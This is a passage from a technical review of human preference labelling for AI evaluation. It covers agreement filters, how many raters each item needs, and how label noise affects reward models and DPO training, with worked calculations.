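About 13% of the labels would then be wrong, and a judge that always picked the truly better proposal would score 87%. These figures depend on which agreement rate is used in the formula. The summary on Baig and colleagues' website also gives the rate for pairs in which one outside researcher scored both proposals.

| Check | Pairs | Agreement | Perfect judge would score |
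|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated outside opinion | 85 | 77% | 87% |
| One outsider scored both proposals | 50 | 83% | 91% |
| Without the four frequent proposals | at most 52 | 70% | 82% |

The labels are probably more accurate than the outside scores. Each label comes from someone who felt sure after a discussion and saw a large gap, while the outside scores could come from anyone, at any level of confidence. The simulation adds further noise because researchers use the five-point scale differently. If 95% of the labels are right, the outside comparisons would have to be right only 80% of the time to produce 77% agreement, and a perfect judge would agree with the labels 95% of the time. Agreement could also overstate accuracy if the researchers share errors. They came from two organisations and worked from the same rubric, so they could agree on a preference that most of the field would reject.

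The appendix lists how the outsiders voted on each pair. Most outsiders sided with the label on 63 pairs and against it on 16. They were evenly split on six and expressed no preference on seven. If the 16 contested labels were mostly wrong, a good judge ought to disagree with most of them. Fable 5, the best of the AI models in the paper, matched nine of the 16, about what coin flips would give. It matched 64% of the 63 labels that most outsiders supported, compared with 60% of all 92, so wrong labels explain only a little of its low score.

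### Choosing a filter and testing it on the same data

Baig and colleagues chose their filters because agreement rose when they applied them, and then reported the agreement of the filtered data, so some of the rise may be luck. The first table has six combinations of confidence and stage. If true agreement were 53% in all of them, a group of 58 comparisons would reach 68% or more about 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of the six would stray that far above 53% is about 6% if every comparison is independent, and probably higher because many of them share a researcher or a proposal.

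In the paper's defence, anyone would have guessed beforehand that confident opinions after a discussion are the best ones, and the team didn't try dozens of odd rules and pick the most successful. The filters also use only the labelling researcher's own confidence and scores, so no individual pair got into the benchmark because an outsider agreed with it.

A fresh sample would show how much of the gain is real. The team collected data on 24 more prompts, with four of the ten researchers and a slightly different way of generating proposals. Agreement was much lower, and the team left these prompts out because it considered the data worse. It may well have been right, but leaving out a batch because its raters disagreed is itself an agreement filter, so the 77% describes only the batch the team kept.

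### Filters that look for agreement

Many preference datasets use the votes themselves to decide which data to keep. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five annotations per response and kept the three that agreed most. Together with other quality checks, this excluded about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) also kept the three closest votes, using a six-point scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. It removed the 10% of items where those votes were more than two points apart, then another 22% whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues later reused the closest-three-votes filter for *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

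Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second. The paper presents this as a sign of good reliability.

The same filters would produce nearly the same figures from random votes. If three people each picked one of the six options at random, the first filter would keep the 28% of items where all three votes fall on one side or the votes mix only −1 and 1. Weighted kappa on these items would be 0.83, or 0.76 if moving from −1 to 1 counts as one step instead of two. Leaving out the zero averages would raise it to 0.86 or 0.77. The annotators clearly weren't voting at random, because their raw kappa was 0.489 and few items failed the first filter. But the kappas after filtering mostly reflect the filters, so the raw kappa is the better measure of how well the annotators agreed.

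The first filter can't remove any item with five votes, because at least three of the votes must fall on the same side of zero, and three votes on one side are never more than two points apart. An item therefore passes even if the panel splits 3–2 with strong preferences on both sides. But the filter removes an item with only three votes of −1, −1 and 1, although the annotators barely disagree. Because the filter is stricter with smaller panels, it treats similar disagreements differently in datasets with three to five votes per item.

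In *Omni-Reward*, three doctoral students compared AI outputs under written criteria. They discarded 23% of the samples for criteria that were too vague or too specific and 15% because the annotators disagreed. If both percentages refer to the original total, as the paper's combined figure of 38% suggests, about one in five of the samples with usable criteria was disputed. The paper reports an alpha of 0.701 but doesn't state whether the team calculated it before or after the removals, which makes it harder to interpret. If only unanimous samples were kept, the team must have calculated it before the removals, since alpha would be 1 afterwards. If samples with a 2–1 vote were also kept, the team could have calculated it at either point.

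The scoring rule can also inflate agreement figures. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), on biases in preference models, reports human agreement of 72% to 86% for five kinds of bias. It leaves out ties and fully split votes, then counts a 3–0 vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two-thirds, so agreement can't fall below 67%. Three people flipping coins would score 75%, or 71% if they could also call ties at random. The lowest reported figure, 71.9% for comparisons about length, is therefore no evidence that the annotators agreed more than chance would predict. The 85.7% for vagueness means that more than half of those votes were unanimous.

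### A threshold of 0.60

Some projects require a minimum level of agreement, but what that minimum means depends on how they calculate agreement. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents TasteBench (unrelated to *TASTE*), a set of paired posters, brand designs, book samples and technical documents. Each item needs at least three expert votes and "percent agreement" of 0.60 or more. "Percent agreement" can mean the share of the panel that chose the winner or the share of pairs of experts who voted alike.

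| Vote | Majority share | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4–3 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

If the 0.60 threshold refers to the majority's share of the votes, it keeps every 2–1 and 3–2 split, so it excludes nothing when three or five experts choose between two options. If it refers to the share of pairs of experts who agree, it excludes all of those splits, and a panel of three has to be unanimous. For the five designers' votes on AI-generated images, the first reading would keep every image pair, while the second would drop the 46.6% that split 3–2.

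Wu and colleagues' threshold refers to the majority share, since they explain that it amounts to a two-thirds majority with three raters. It removed none of their 250 pairs. If it had applied to pairwise agreement instead, it would have removed only three, because the experts were unanimous on the other 247.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such high agreement mainly shows that the pairs were easy. They deliberately paired good work with bad, and all five AI models tested scored 100% in three of the four subject areas. The first version of the dataset also had flaws that no agreement threshold could catch. The preferred item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always picked the first item would have beaten most human panels in this field. Another program that looked for telltale words in the file names scored 91.2%. Wu and colleagues shuffled the order before testing the models,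 and they recommend that other projects publish the scores of such trivial programs next to those of the models.

### How filtering favours easy items

Experts agree more often on easy comparisons, so any filter on agreement keeps too many of them. *Whose Gold?* also cautions about this for its unanimous items from MultiPref. Comparisons are also easier when the AI systems differ greatly in quality, as they did on MT-Bench. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts judged long research answers from six systems, several of them similar in quality. Their agreement rose substantially when the analysis included only one strong, one middling and one weak system.

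The half-easy, half-hard dataset shows how much the measures can differ. Experts label 90% of the easy items correctly and 50% of the hard ones. In this example, a panel of three labels every item, and the project keeps only the items with unanimous votes.

| Measure | All items | Unanimous items |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between panel members | 66% | 100% |
| Agreement of a new expert with the label | 69% | 80% |
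| Labels that are right | 74% | 87% |
| Share of hard items | 50% | 26% |

After filtering for unanimous votes, agreement within the panel is 100% by definition, so it can't be used to measure the labels' reliability. Agreement with a held-out rater is a much better measure, and it is 80%. The filter improves the labels, but mostly by removing hard items.

A new expert, or an AI judge with the same abilities, would score 69% on the full benchmark and 80% on the filtered one without being any better at the task. On ordinary work, where half of the comparisons are again hard, that judge would be right 70% of the time.

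## Simulations and resampling studies of how many raters are needed

A project with a fixed number of expert votes can divide them among N items, with K votes each. Researchers have recommended values of K from one to more than a hundred, but they were trying to measure different things, so they disagree less than this range suggests.

### More items or more votes per item

Suppose the project wants to know how often experts prefer a new model's output to an old one's, averaged over all the items it could have asked about. Let V_items be the variance between items in the share of experts who prefer the new model, and V_votes the average variance between votes on the same item. If a different expert casts every vote, the variance of the estimated average is

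V_items/N + V_votes/(NK).

Adding items shrinks both terms, while adding votes per item shrinks only the second. If items are free and the budget covers T votes, then the number of items, N, is T/K, where K is the number of votes per item. The variance becomes (K × V_items + V_votes)/T, which is smallest when K is one.

Items usually cost something, because someone has to write the prompt and check that it makes sense. Let one item cost c times as much as one vote, and let B be the budget measured in votes. The project can then afford B/(c + K) items, and the variance is

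(V_items + V_votes/K)(c + K)/B.

Multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on K: K × V_items, which grows with K, and c × V_votes/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of votes per item is

K = √(c × V_votes / V_items).

In a project like *GDPval*, each item needs a finished piece of work from a professional. If that work takes six hours and grading takes one, c is 6. If two graders agree on 70% of items and the labels are balanced, V_votes is half the disagreement rate, or 0.15, and V_items is the rest of the total variance of 0.25, or 0.10. The best K is then √(6 × 0.15/0.10) = 3. With 900 hours available, the project has these options.

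| Votes per item | Items | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | 4.4 points |
| 3 | 100 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 82 | 4.0 points |
| 9 | 60 | 4.4 points |

The standard error rises only slightly when K is a few votes away from the best value. Five votes per item are almost as good as three, and even one or nine would add only half a point. If items were free, 900 items with one vote each would give a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 points for 300 items with three votes each.

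A small pilot with two votes per item is enough to estimate the ratio of within-item to between-item variance. For balanced two-way votes, this ratio equals (1 − κ)/κ, where κ is the kappa agreement statistic, so the less the experts agree, the more votes each item needs.

A model's average vote share can differ from the share of items it wins by majority. If 60% of experts prefer the new model's output on every item, its average vote share is 60%, but with a large enough panel it would win every item. One vote per item estimates the average vote share well but can't distinguish this case from one in which all experts prefer the new model on 60% of items and none do on the rest.

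### One label per item for choosing the better judge

Many benchmarks only need to identify the better of two systems. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying it. Their theorem covers binary classifiers, which sort items into two classes. These include reward models and AI judges that pick the preferred output of a pair.

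Three votes per item illustrate the reason. As before, wrong labels multiply the measured gap between two judges by 2L − 1. At q = 0.7, a majority of three raises L, the share of correct labels, from 0.70 to 0.784, which makes the measured gap 1.42 times as large. But the same budget covers only a third as many items, so the random error in the gap is √3, or about 1.73, times as large. For any q above one half, the gap grows by a factor of at most 1.5, so the random error always grows more.

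Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and the other 75%, with independent errors and q = 0.7. If the project has 1,500 votes and settles ties with a coin toss, it picks the better judge about 90% of the time with one vote per item, 86% with three and 84% with five.

Comparing the gap with the random error in this way gives only rough bounds on the chance of a wrong choice, so it isn't a proof. Dorner and Hardt used Cramér's theorem, a result about rare events, to find how fast that chance shrinks as the dataset grows. Their proof holds only for large enough budgets. For smaller budgets, they calculated the probabilities directly for nearly five billion combinations of dataset size, panel size and accuracy. They found no exceptions apart from tiny differences they attributed to rounding, and they conjecture that the result holds for every budget.

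The theorem assumes that a voter is more likely right than wrong on every item. Convincing invented citations could violate this assumption. The theorem also assumes that labels are at least as accurate on items only the better judge gets right as on items only the worse judge gets right. Suppose only the better judge is right on 12% of items, and voters are right 70% of the time on these because the better output is short and plain. Only the worse judge is right on another 8%, and voters are right 90% of the time on those. With one vote per item, the worse judge scores 1.6 points higher on average, and labelling more items only increases confidence in the wrong conclusion. With nine votes per item, the better judge leads by 1.6 points.

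Another assumption is that the label improvements from majority voting don't fall mainly on items where they help the better judge. Dorner and Hardt consider violations of these assumptions unusual. They also make exceptions for projects where items are expensive and for projects that need a judge's exact accuracy, because single votes understate it.

Dorner and Hardt leave open whether a scheme that uses fewer votes, such as asking a third expert only when the first two disagree, could match single votes. A rough calculation suggests that it couldn't. At q = 0.7, this scheme uses 2.42 votes per item on average and produces the same labels as a majority of three. The measured gap is again 1.42 times as large as with single votes, but for the same total number of votes, the random error is √2.42, or 1.56, times as large. By this comparison, single votes do better at every q above one half,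 as long as all items are equally hard.

### *Forest vs Tree*

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. On every dataset they studied, a budget of 1,000 votes or fewer was enough to tell two models apart by at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten votes per item.

Pandita and colleagues started from four collections of crowd ratings. Toxicity contains 107,620 social media comments, DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and D3code contains 4,554 texts that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. In the fourth, five raters answered several questions about each of 2,000 tweets about jobs, and the researchers used two of these questions as separate datasets.

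Since no dataset has enough votes to try every combination of N and K, the researchers built a simulator. For each imaginary item, it draws a set of vote shares, such as 70% "safe" and 30% "unsafe", from a distribution fitted to one of the datasets. It then draws K human votes and K answers for Model A from these shares, so Model A imitates the human population perfectly. Model B's answers come from a mixture of vote shares and random noise, with 30% noise in the main results. The simulator repeats this 1,000 times to test whether A's advantage is larger than chance would explain, with the usual cutoff of 5%.

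The result depends on how the simulator scores the models. "Accuracy" compares a model's most common answer with the most common human vote. "Total variation" adds up the differences between the model's answer shares and the human vote shares.

| Dataset | Answer options | Accuracy: total votes | Accuracy: votes per item | Total variation: total votes | Total variation: votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
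| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 12 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two votes per item worked best on four of the five datasets, as Dorner and Hardt's theorem would suggest. The fifth dataset has twelve answer options, and a few votes often fail to show which of the twelve is most common. In artificial data with one option more common than the rest, the best number of votes per item for accuracy rose from 1 with two options to 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. The case for single votes is therefore weaker when raters can also call a tie (three options) or use a five-point preference scale (five options) than when they choose only between A and B.

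The large values of K for total variation need more caution. They gave the strongest statistical result at that budget, but a smaller K might also have been enough. A budget of 1,000 votes with 120 per item covers only about eight items, and the last row of the table describes a benchmark with a single item. So few items can be enough in the simulator because A matches the human vote shares on every item and B departs from them on every item. A real model can be better on average and still be worse on many items, so eight items would be a poor sample.

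In the same simulations, a much smaller K was better by another criterion, the width of the confidence interval for the difference between the models. Pandita and colleagues found that for total variation this interval was narrowest with one to eight votes per item. More votes widened the interval but often increased the measured difference even more, which is why a large K did better on the significance test.

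In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for general readers, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for checking a model against the majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. They also write that one, three or five raters per item are often insufficient. That fits the goal of capturing the range of opinion, but their accuracy results don't support it for labels with two options.

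### Majority answers and ranges of opinion

An example shows why the theorem and the simulations don't conflict. Suppose that on every item, 70% of experts prefer output A. One model imitates the population by choosing A 70% of the time, and another always chooses A.

| Votes and answers per item | Distance of the imitating model | Distance of the model that always chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
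| 3 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The distances are average total variation, so lower is better. The imitating model reproduces the range of opinion perfectly, but with one vote per item it scores worse than the model that always chooses A. It scores slightly better with three votes and clearly better with twenty. If the goal is instead to name the majority's choice, the model that always chooses A is perfect, and one vote per item is enough to rank it first, since it matches 70% of votes and the imitating model matches 58%.

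Soft labels need many votes for the same reason. If a share p of experts prefers A, the standard error of the share observed in a panel of K is √(p(1 − p)/K). With p at 0.6, the standard error is 22 percentage points for five votes, 10 points for about 25 votes and 5 points for about 100. A soft label of 0.6 from a 3–2 vote is therefore a very rough estimate. Thousands of such labels can still be useful together, but labelling more items doesn't make any one item's share more precise.

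Adding votes from AI judges doesn't help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the vote shares of 32 language models with those of people on three language tasks. The models' shares were about as accurate as those from 2.3, 3.4 and 3.8 randomly drawn human votes. Extrapolating from these results, they estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than four human votes on any of the tasks.

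### Graded ratings

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn, et al., 2026) used a similar simulator for ratings on a scale. The simulator gives each item an average rating and a spread, both drawn from distributions fitted to real data. Model A again imitates the raters perfectly, and model B deviates from them slightly.

When models were scored by mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's rating and the human average), even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each to show a significant difference. That is 25,000 ratings, far more than most test sets have. With a fixed budget, as many as 100 raters per item could work better than fewer raters on more items.

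When Homan and colleagues instead counted "wins", the share of items on which model A came closer than model B to the human average, the best split shifted toward more items with fewer ratings. They explain that extra ratings often change the errors without changing the winner. For example, if the errors of A and B are 0.10 and 0.12 in one sample and 0.11 and 0.12 in the next, A wins both times. Preference labels are like wins in that they record which output is better but not by how much.

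The recommendation of up to 100 raters is also an extrapolation. The two datasets that the paper describes in most detail have five ratings per item, too few to show how ratings of a single item are distributed. Homan and colleagues therefore assumed a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at the ends of the scale. If people split into two groups on an item, ratings from 100 real people would be distributed quite differently from 100 simulated ratings.

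### When the same people rate many items

So far every vote has come from a new person, but in an expert project the same few people usually judge everything. If the same K experts vote on every item, the variance of the average has a third term:

V_items/N + V_raters/K + V_rest/(NK).

V_raters is the variance between experts in their general leaning, and V_rest is the remaining variation between votes on an item. Adding items doesn't reduce the middle term, which can matter even when it looks negligible. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench's verdicts, but if three such physicians judged an unlimited number of answers, the estimated share of criteria met would still have a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

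Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real votes. In one version they drew new raters for each item, so votes by the same person were no longer linked across items. In another they sampled raters and kept each rater's votes together. Everyone in the DICES dataset rated every conversation, so they could draw a rater's complete set of votes. In the Toxicity dataset, the same raters judged batches of 20 comments, so they kept each rater's votes together within a batch.

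Keeping each person's votes together raised the best K from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity when the metric was mean absolute error between the models' answer shares and the human vote shares. The smallest sufficient budget on Toxicity also doubled from 500 to 1,000 votes. Treating every vote as independent makes a dataset look more informative than it is.

The new values of K are less precise than they look. The team did not test any K above 100, so the best value for DICES could be higher. Toxicity has only five raters per comment, so a panel of 20 includes the same people several times. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results began to resemble those for Toxicity, which they suspect was due to the small number of raters. The low values for Toxicity may therefore reflect how few people rated each comment, and might not hold for toxicity ratings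 in general.

The number of votes needed also depends on how much the models differ. In the main results, the team altered 30% of the weaker model's answers. When they altered only 20%, the minimum number of votes needed for mean absolute error on DICES rose from 1,000 to 2,500, with each person's votes kept together. Accuracy didn't reach significance even with 50,000 votes.

For accuracy, one vote per item was still best on Toxicity here, but the best K was 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code, compared with 1 and 2 in *Forest vs Tree*. This doesn't contradict Dorner and Hardt's theorem, because the theorem assumes that each judge gives one fixed answer, while a larger K in these simulations also gives each model more answers per item. The two simulations also generate the weaker model's errors differently. Still, the advantage of single votes depends on more than using accuracy as the measure.

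### Gains that stop at six raters or three

Some researchers have found that the gains from extra raters level off at much smaller panel sizes. In *KαLOS finds Consensus*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026) simulated panels of 2 to 18 annotators drawing boxes around objects in images and labeling them. Their agreement score rose quickly with the first few annotators and only slowly after six to eight. They compare this result with NuCLS, a dataset of cell images in which labels from non-pathologists stopped improving after about six people per image region.

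Adding equally good raters doesn't normally raise an agreement coefficient such as alpha. The increase here probably comes from the step that matches boxes drawn around the same object, which is easier with more boxes to compare. Preference votes don't need this step, so the plateau at six to eight is weak evidence about panels that choose between two outputs. The NuCLS result is more relevant because it concerns the labels themselves, although naming a cell type differs from judging an answer.

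In a more directly applicable simulation, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst divided the annotators into two groups with different conventions. Agreement was higher with five annotators against one than with three against three or three against two. When a panel has two camps of similar size, adding members to both doesn't bring it closer to consensus.

*AltRA-Test* recommends three human votes per item for testing whether an AI model can replace one member of a panel. In its simulations with 200 items, models that were more accurate than the humans passed at least 98% of the time at every panel size from three to seven. Larger panels cost more and hardly improved the decision. But three is also the smallest panel the test allows, so the simulations can't show whether two would be enough.

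These results apply to tasks with four answer options. With two options and 200 items, more accurate models passed only 82% of the time, so a project with ordinary preference pairs needs more items. The paper also advises against using the test when the human agreement coefficient is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random begins to pass when agreement is close to zero. The five-designer panels judging generated images averaged about 0.15, which is below that cutoff.

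### From crowd raters to experts

The variance formulas and Dorner and Hardt's theorem apply to any voters who meet their assumptions. The simulated values of K are less transferable because they come from crowd ratings of toxicity, offensiveness, chatbot safety and job tweets, and none of these datasets had specialists choosing between two AI outputs. Experts often agree with each other about as much as crowdworkers do, so the ratio of V_votes to V_items may be similar, but a project can measure its own ratio cheaply. Pandita and colleagues also couldn't afford to test the splits from *Forest vs Tree* on newly collected votes.

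Cost changes the best K more predictably. Suppose an item costs $5 to prepare and kappa is 0.4. If a crowdworker's vote costs 10 cents, c is 50 and the best K for estimating an average is about nine. If a physician's vote costs $50, c is 0.1 and the formula gives a K below one, so the project should buy one vote per item. When only the average matters, projects should therefore collect fewer votes per item if experts are expensive, though many benchmark builders do the opposite.

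Those single votes should come from as many experts as possible. If one physician labels all 3,000 items, the average depends entirely on that person's standards, however small its calculated standard error. Randomly splitting the items among five physicians, 600 each, costs the same and reduces this dependence, although five is still a small sample of the profession. Dorner and Hardt also recommend first collecting several votes on a small set of items, to find where people disagree and improve the instructions, and then labeling the rest once each.

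Resampling votes can't make up for a shortage of experts. A simulated panel of 100 drawn from five cardiologists contains only five people's opinions. Most expert projects are too small to show how a whole profession would vote on each item. For that purpose, it would be better to ask many experts about a few items than to publish precise-looking vote shares for thousands of items.

The values below assume that voters are usually right or, for soft labels, that they are a random sample of the population of interest. The row for correct labels uses Condorcet's formula, which also assumes independent errors.

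| Purpose | Quantity to stabilise | Supported votes per item (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often experts prefer a model | Average vote share over all items | 1 if items are free, otherwise √(c × V_votes/V_items) |
| Find the better of two AI judges | Difference in accuracy on two-way labels | 1 |
| Test whether an AI judge can replace an expert | Agreement of the panel after the swap | 3, with more than 200 items for two-way votes |
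| Get 90% of individual labels right | Majority label of each item | 5 if q = 0.8, 9 if q = 0.7 |
| Publish soft labels | Vote share on each item | About 25 for a standard error of 10 points |
| Compare models on graded ratings | Mean absolute error | At least 25 with 1,000 items, in crowd simulations |
| Compare how well models match the range of opinion | Distance between answer shares and vote shares | More than 10, and often 40 or more, in crowd simulations |

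## What noisy panel labels do to trained models

A reward model learns from thousands of items, so a single wrong label does little harm, and the pattern of errors matters more. If the errors are random, the model still learns which outputs people prefer, but it needs more data and underestimates the differences between them. If the errors are mainly on one kind of answer, the model can learn the opposite of the true preference.

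### Random flips and biased flips

Suppose people prefer output A to output B with probability p, and random slips then flip a share ε of the labels. The labels favour A with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

This rearranges to p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so if ε is below one half, p′ is on the same side of one half as p. With enough data, a Bradley–Terry model learns a score difference of log(p′/(1 − p′)), so the flips shrink A's lead but don't reverse it. At a flip rate of 20%, the leads change as follows.

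| True lead | A wins, clean labels | A wins, 20% flipped | Learned lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

Flipped labels shrink large leads more than small ones, which can reverse the order of two outputs that nobody compared directly. Suppose B leads C by 2 points, C leads D by 2, and A leads D by 4.2, so A is slightly better than B. If people compare only those three pairs, flipping 20% of the labels reduces the leads to 0.99, 0.99 and 1.33. The model then places B 1.97 points above D and A only 1.33 above D, so it wrongly ranks B above A. This doesn't happen if people compare every pair equally often.

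Errors that depend on the item are more dangerous. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give the general formula, in which the flip rate depends on the item and on which output is better:

p′ = (1 − ε_A)p + ε_B(1 − p),

where ε_A is the flip rate when A is better and ε_B the rate when B is better. Take the experts who are right 80% of the time when the longer output is better but only 60% of the time when the shorter one is. If the shorter output is better on 60% of some type of question, their votes favour the longer one on 0.8 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 56%. A reward model trained on these votes learns to prefer length where brevity is better.

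With single votes, this reversal occurs whenever the shorter output is better on more than half but less than 75% of the questions. Using majority labels from five such experts lowers the upper limit only to 71%, so a larger panel barely helps.

### How majority labels exaggerate preferences

If 60% of a profession prefers A, a single randomly drawn expert favours A 60% of the time, but the majority of five favours A 68% of the time. A reward model trained on such majority labels overestimates the strength of the preference. The score difference that fits 68% is 0.77, nearly twice the 0.41 that fits 60%.

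| Share preferring A | Lead learned from single votes | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 2.21 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 2.79 | 3.91 |

The larger score differences also affect the language model. Doubling every difference has the same effect as halving β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the model drifts further than the developer intended. Raising β would compensate if every difference grew by the same factor, but the factor depends on how divided the experts are and how many voted.

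Exaggeration is worse still when most experts share a mistake. If each expert has a 30% chance of spotting an invented citation, a model trained on single votes learns a lead of 0.85 for the wrong output. Training on majority labels from five experts increases that lead to 1.64.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyzed how majority voting affects trained models in *How many labelers do you have?*. In their model, m people vote independently on each item, and the chance of each vote depends on a weighted sum of the item's features. A model fitted to the individual votes recovers the correct weights. A model fitted to the majority labels gets the relative sizes of the weights right but makes them all too large, by a factor that grows like √m.

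Majority labels also discard information from the votes. In this theory, the variance of the estimated direction falls like 1/m with separate votes but only like 1/√m with majority labels. A majority label is informative mainly on close items, because on clear ones it is almost always the same. In the Bradley–Terry model, a majority label from five votes carries as much information about the score difference as 3.5 separate votes when the profession is evenly split, 2.7 when it splits 70–30, and 0.6 when it splits 90–10.

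Separate votes lose this advantage if the formula that links scores to votes is wrong, for instance because experts differ in how sharply they distinguish good outputs from bad. Extra votes on the same item don't correct this error. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, the variance with separate votes eventually stops falling as m grows, while majority labels keep improving slowly. But in their experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, separate votes gave better-calibrated predictions and fewer classification errors than majority labels.

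Training on soft labels is nearly the same as training on each vote separately. The average loss over three votes for A and two for B equals the loss for a soft label of 0.6 for A. The two methods differ only when panels vary in size, because training on separate votes gives an item with five votes more weight than an item with three.

### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers usually measure the effect of noise by starting with labels they treat as correct and flipping a known share. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* with T5-Large, which is small by current standards at 770 million parameters. They trained it with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in dialogues. A larger model trained on human preferences supplied the original labels and also judged how often the trained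 model's outputs beat those of the model before DPO.

The team corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. Below 30% noise, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of the labels wrong but did harm at 50%.

Most panels probably fall on the flatter part of this curve. The five designers' majority labels were wrong on perhaps 17% to 30% of image pairs. At q = 0.7, enlarging a panel from three experts to five lowers the error rate from 22% to 16%. Based on Gao and colleagues' figures, that would raise the win rate by about five points at most. This estimate applies to errors like the ones they injected, and a shared bias could lower the win rate more at the same error rate.

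Gao and colleagues also estimate that 20% to 40% of the preferences used in practice are noisy, which is probably too high. For human votes on MT-Bench, they give a range of 19% to 37%, which matches how often two people disagreed. But if two people disagree on 19% of items and make independent errors, each is wrong on only about 11%.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) tested newer models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, with DPO and two related methods. They used Anthropic's persona datasets, which are about behaviours a model might show, and flipped 0% to 50% of the labels in five-point steps. Accuracy held up well for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's internal representations of the two classes were far apart. It fell sooner, and almost linearly, for "desire to remove safety precautions", where the representations were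 closer together.

The distance between the two classes depends on the model as well as the data. For the safety behaviour, it was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and robustness to noise increased in the same order. A developer can't predict the effect of a 20% error rate from results on a different model, because their own may tolerate the same labels better or worse.

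Im and Li's theory also helps explain why the damage accelerates. The number of items needed to keep the error low grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. Relative to clean data, a flip rate of 10% multiplies the requirement by 1.6, 20% by 2.8, 30% by 6.3 and 40% by 25. With a dataset of fixed size, raising the flip rate from 0 to 10% therefore does far less damage than raising it from 30% to 40%.

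Evidence is mixed on whether the type of error matters. Gao and colleagues compared fully random label flips with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs, and found similar harm at equal error rates. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found a large difference in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. With about 25% of comparisons wrong, one method's average final return fell from 262 to 70 when the flips were independent of the pair, but only to 258 when they fell on near-ties. A version of the method with a critic, which learns to predict future reward, scored 259 even with independent flips.

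The difference between the two measures may explain part of the conflict. Gao and colleagues' win rate counts a slight improvement as a full win, so errors on close pairs can lower it as much as errors on clear ones. In contrast, a lander that picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal manoeuvres loses hardly any return. If so, wrong labels on split votes do more harm when every small improvement matters than when the main aim is to avoid serious mistakes.

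### The robust DPO loss

If a project knows the flip rate, it can correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed the loss

[(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε),

where loss(label) is the ordinary DPO loss, −log of the probability that the model gives the labelled winner. The second term subtracts the loss for the opposite label, which on average cancels the effect of the flips.

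At a flip rate of 20%, the formula becomes 1.33 × loss(label) − 0.33 × loss(reversed label). Suppose A really is better and the model currently gives it a 73% chance of winning.

1. The ordinary loss is 0.313 if the label says A and 1.313 if it says B.
2. If the label is right, the robust loss is 1.33 × 0.313 − 0.33 × 1.313 = −0.02.
3. If the label is wrong, it is 1.33 × 1.313 − 0.33 × 0.313 = 1.647.
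4. The average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, the loss that a clean label would have given.

The correction also restores the strength of the updates. In ordinary DPO, each label pulls the model towards the labelled winner with a weight equal to the probability the model gives the other output. Here the weight is 0.27 for a right label and 0.73 for a wrong one, so with 20% flips the net pull towards A is 0.8 × 0.27 − 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.07. The robust loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or one third, to every weight, which returns the net pull to 0.27, its value without flips. However, individual wrong labels also pull harder, so results from a small dataset are less stable.

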